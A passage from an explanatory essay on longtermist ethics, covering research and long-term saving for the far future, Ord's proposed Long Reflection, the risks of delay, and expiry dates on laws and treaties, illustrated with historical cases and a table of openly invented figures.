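MacAskill would add smaller catastrophes to the list. He suggests that a war or pandemic that killed billions of people, but not everyone, might destroy many of the world's democracies. He suspects that democracy is more widespread now than it would be if history were rerun, so it might not recover fully. He also expects the survivors to be less trusting and less open-minded. If he is right, there are many ways to influence the far future besides preventing extinction. But nobody has shown that these effects would last longer than a few generations,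 and economic evidence from bombed cities gives some reason to doubt that they would.

#### Research and saving

When people don't know which state is better or what would change the odds, they can try to find out. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this makes their case much harder to refute, because even if no existing project does more for the far future than bednets do for the present, researchers might discover one. A critic would have to be nearly certain that no worthwhile option exists or could ever be discovered. Suppose a project is equally likely to save 1,000 lives per $100 or to cause 1,000 deaths, so that its expected value is zero. If a study has a 10% chance of showing which is true, and donors will fund the project only if the study shows that it saves lives, then the study saves an expected 50 lives for every $100 they might later spend.

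That is a strong argument for some research, but its strength depends on how likely the research is to succeed. Thorstad observes that a few hours of reading may reveal options that other people already know about, but it won't reveal deeply hidden ones. Researchers also have to find the answer before the world settles into an end state, and somebody has to act on it.

Saving faces a similar time limit. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that governments could set up a fund that pays out only when it finds a good enough way to help the far future. Investments such as shares and housing earned about 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. At that rate, the fund would grow 868-fold in a century, so its expected value would be 87 times the starting amount even with a 90% chance that a later government would misuse it. At 3% a year, which is closer to the return they expect in future, its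 expected value would not quite double. Benjamin Franklin set a precedent for such long-term saving in 1790, when he gave £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for up to 200 years. By 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia.

Greaves and Tarsney think a little more long-term saving than we have now would be an improvement, even though later managers might waste the money or governments might seize it. But a fund that pays out in 2126 can't influence an event in 2050, so the more likely the world is to settle into an end state this century, the weaker the case for saving until the next.

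#### Delay and the long reflection

A more ambitious way to keep the choice open is to postpone irreversible steps. In *The precipice*, Ord proposes that once humanity has reduced the risk of catastrophe to a low level, it should spend a long period, which he calls the Long Reflection, thinking about what kind of future would be best before committing to one. The Forethought essay suggests smaller measures that could serve the same purpose, including restrictions on claiming resources in space, international agreements to slow the technological upheaval that advanced AI may cause, and laws that expire unless renewed. MacAskill cautions that he has not examined these ideas in depth and that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful.

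Such a period could itself be an end state, depending on how long it is meant to last. Keeping the future open forever, as Karnofsky suggests, would need protection as durable as any dictatorship's, but a temporary delay needs to last only as long as further thought keeps improving the choice.

Suppose a world that settled today would have a 50% chance of choosing well, and each century of reflection halves the gap between its chance and a maximum of 90%. The chance rises to 70% after one century, 80% after two and 85% after three. Suppose also that in every century something might end the reflection early and leave the world in a bad state.

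| Chance per century that something ends the period badly | Best length of reflection | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 centuries | 84% |
| 5% | 3 centuries | 73% |
| 10% | 2 centuries | 65% |
| 30% | None | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a delay can be very valuable without being permanent. They also show why Ord puts safety first. At a 30% risk per century, the world would do better to settle at once than to wait.

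If reflection did not improve people's choices, the chance of choosing well would stay at 50% however long they waited, and every extra century would add danger. So the case for waiting depends on whether people with more time would reach better values, which the evidence about moral convergence leaves uncertain. The case could hold even if people never all agreed, as long as they made fewer mistakes that they themselves would regret, or found compromises that they could not have found in a hurry.

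Delay also favours some possible winners over others. MacAskill considers slowing AI by having one country or group of countries build a lead large enough to let it pause. He acknowledges that this could create a single extremely powerful government, one of the outcomes the delay was supposed to prevent. A ban on settling other star systems raises the same problem, because someone must be able to enforce it.

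Expiry dates may reduce this danger. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, because the living should not be bound by the dead. Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. The temporary terms made other countries more willing to join the United States.

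An expiry date helps only if the people who would have to renew the arrangement are free to refuse. A government that controls the vote can renew its own emergency powers every 19 years for as long as it lasts. A long reflection would therefore most need to protect a balance of power in which no group can end the discussion on its own. That balance would have to hold only while people were still deciding, perhaps a few centuries, and some constitutions have already lasted that long.
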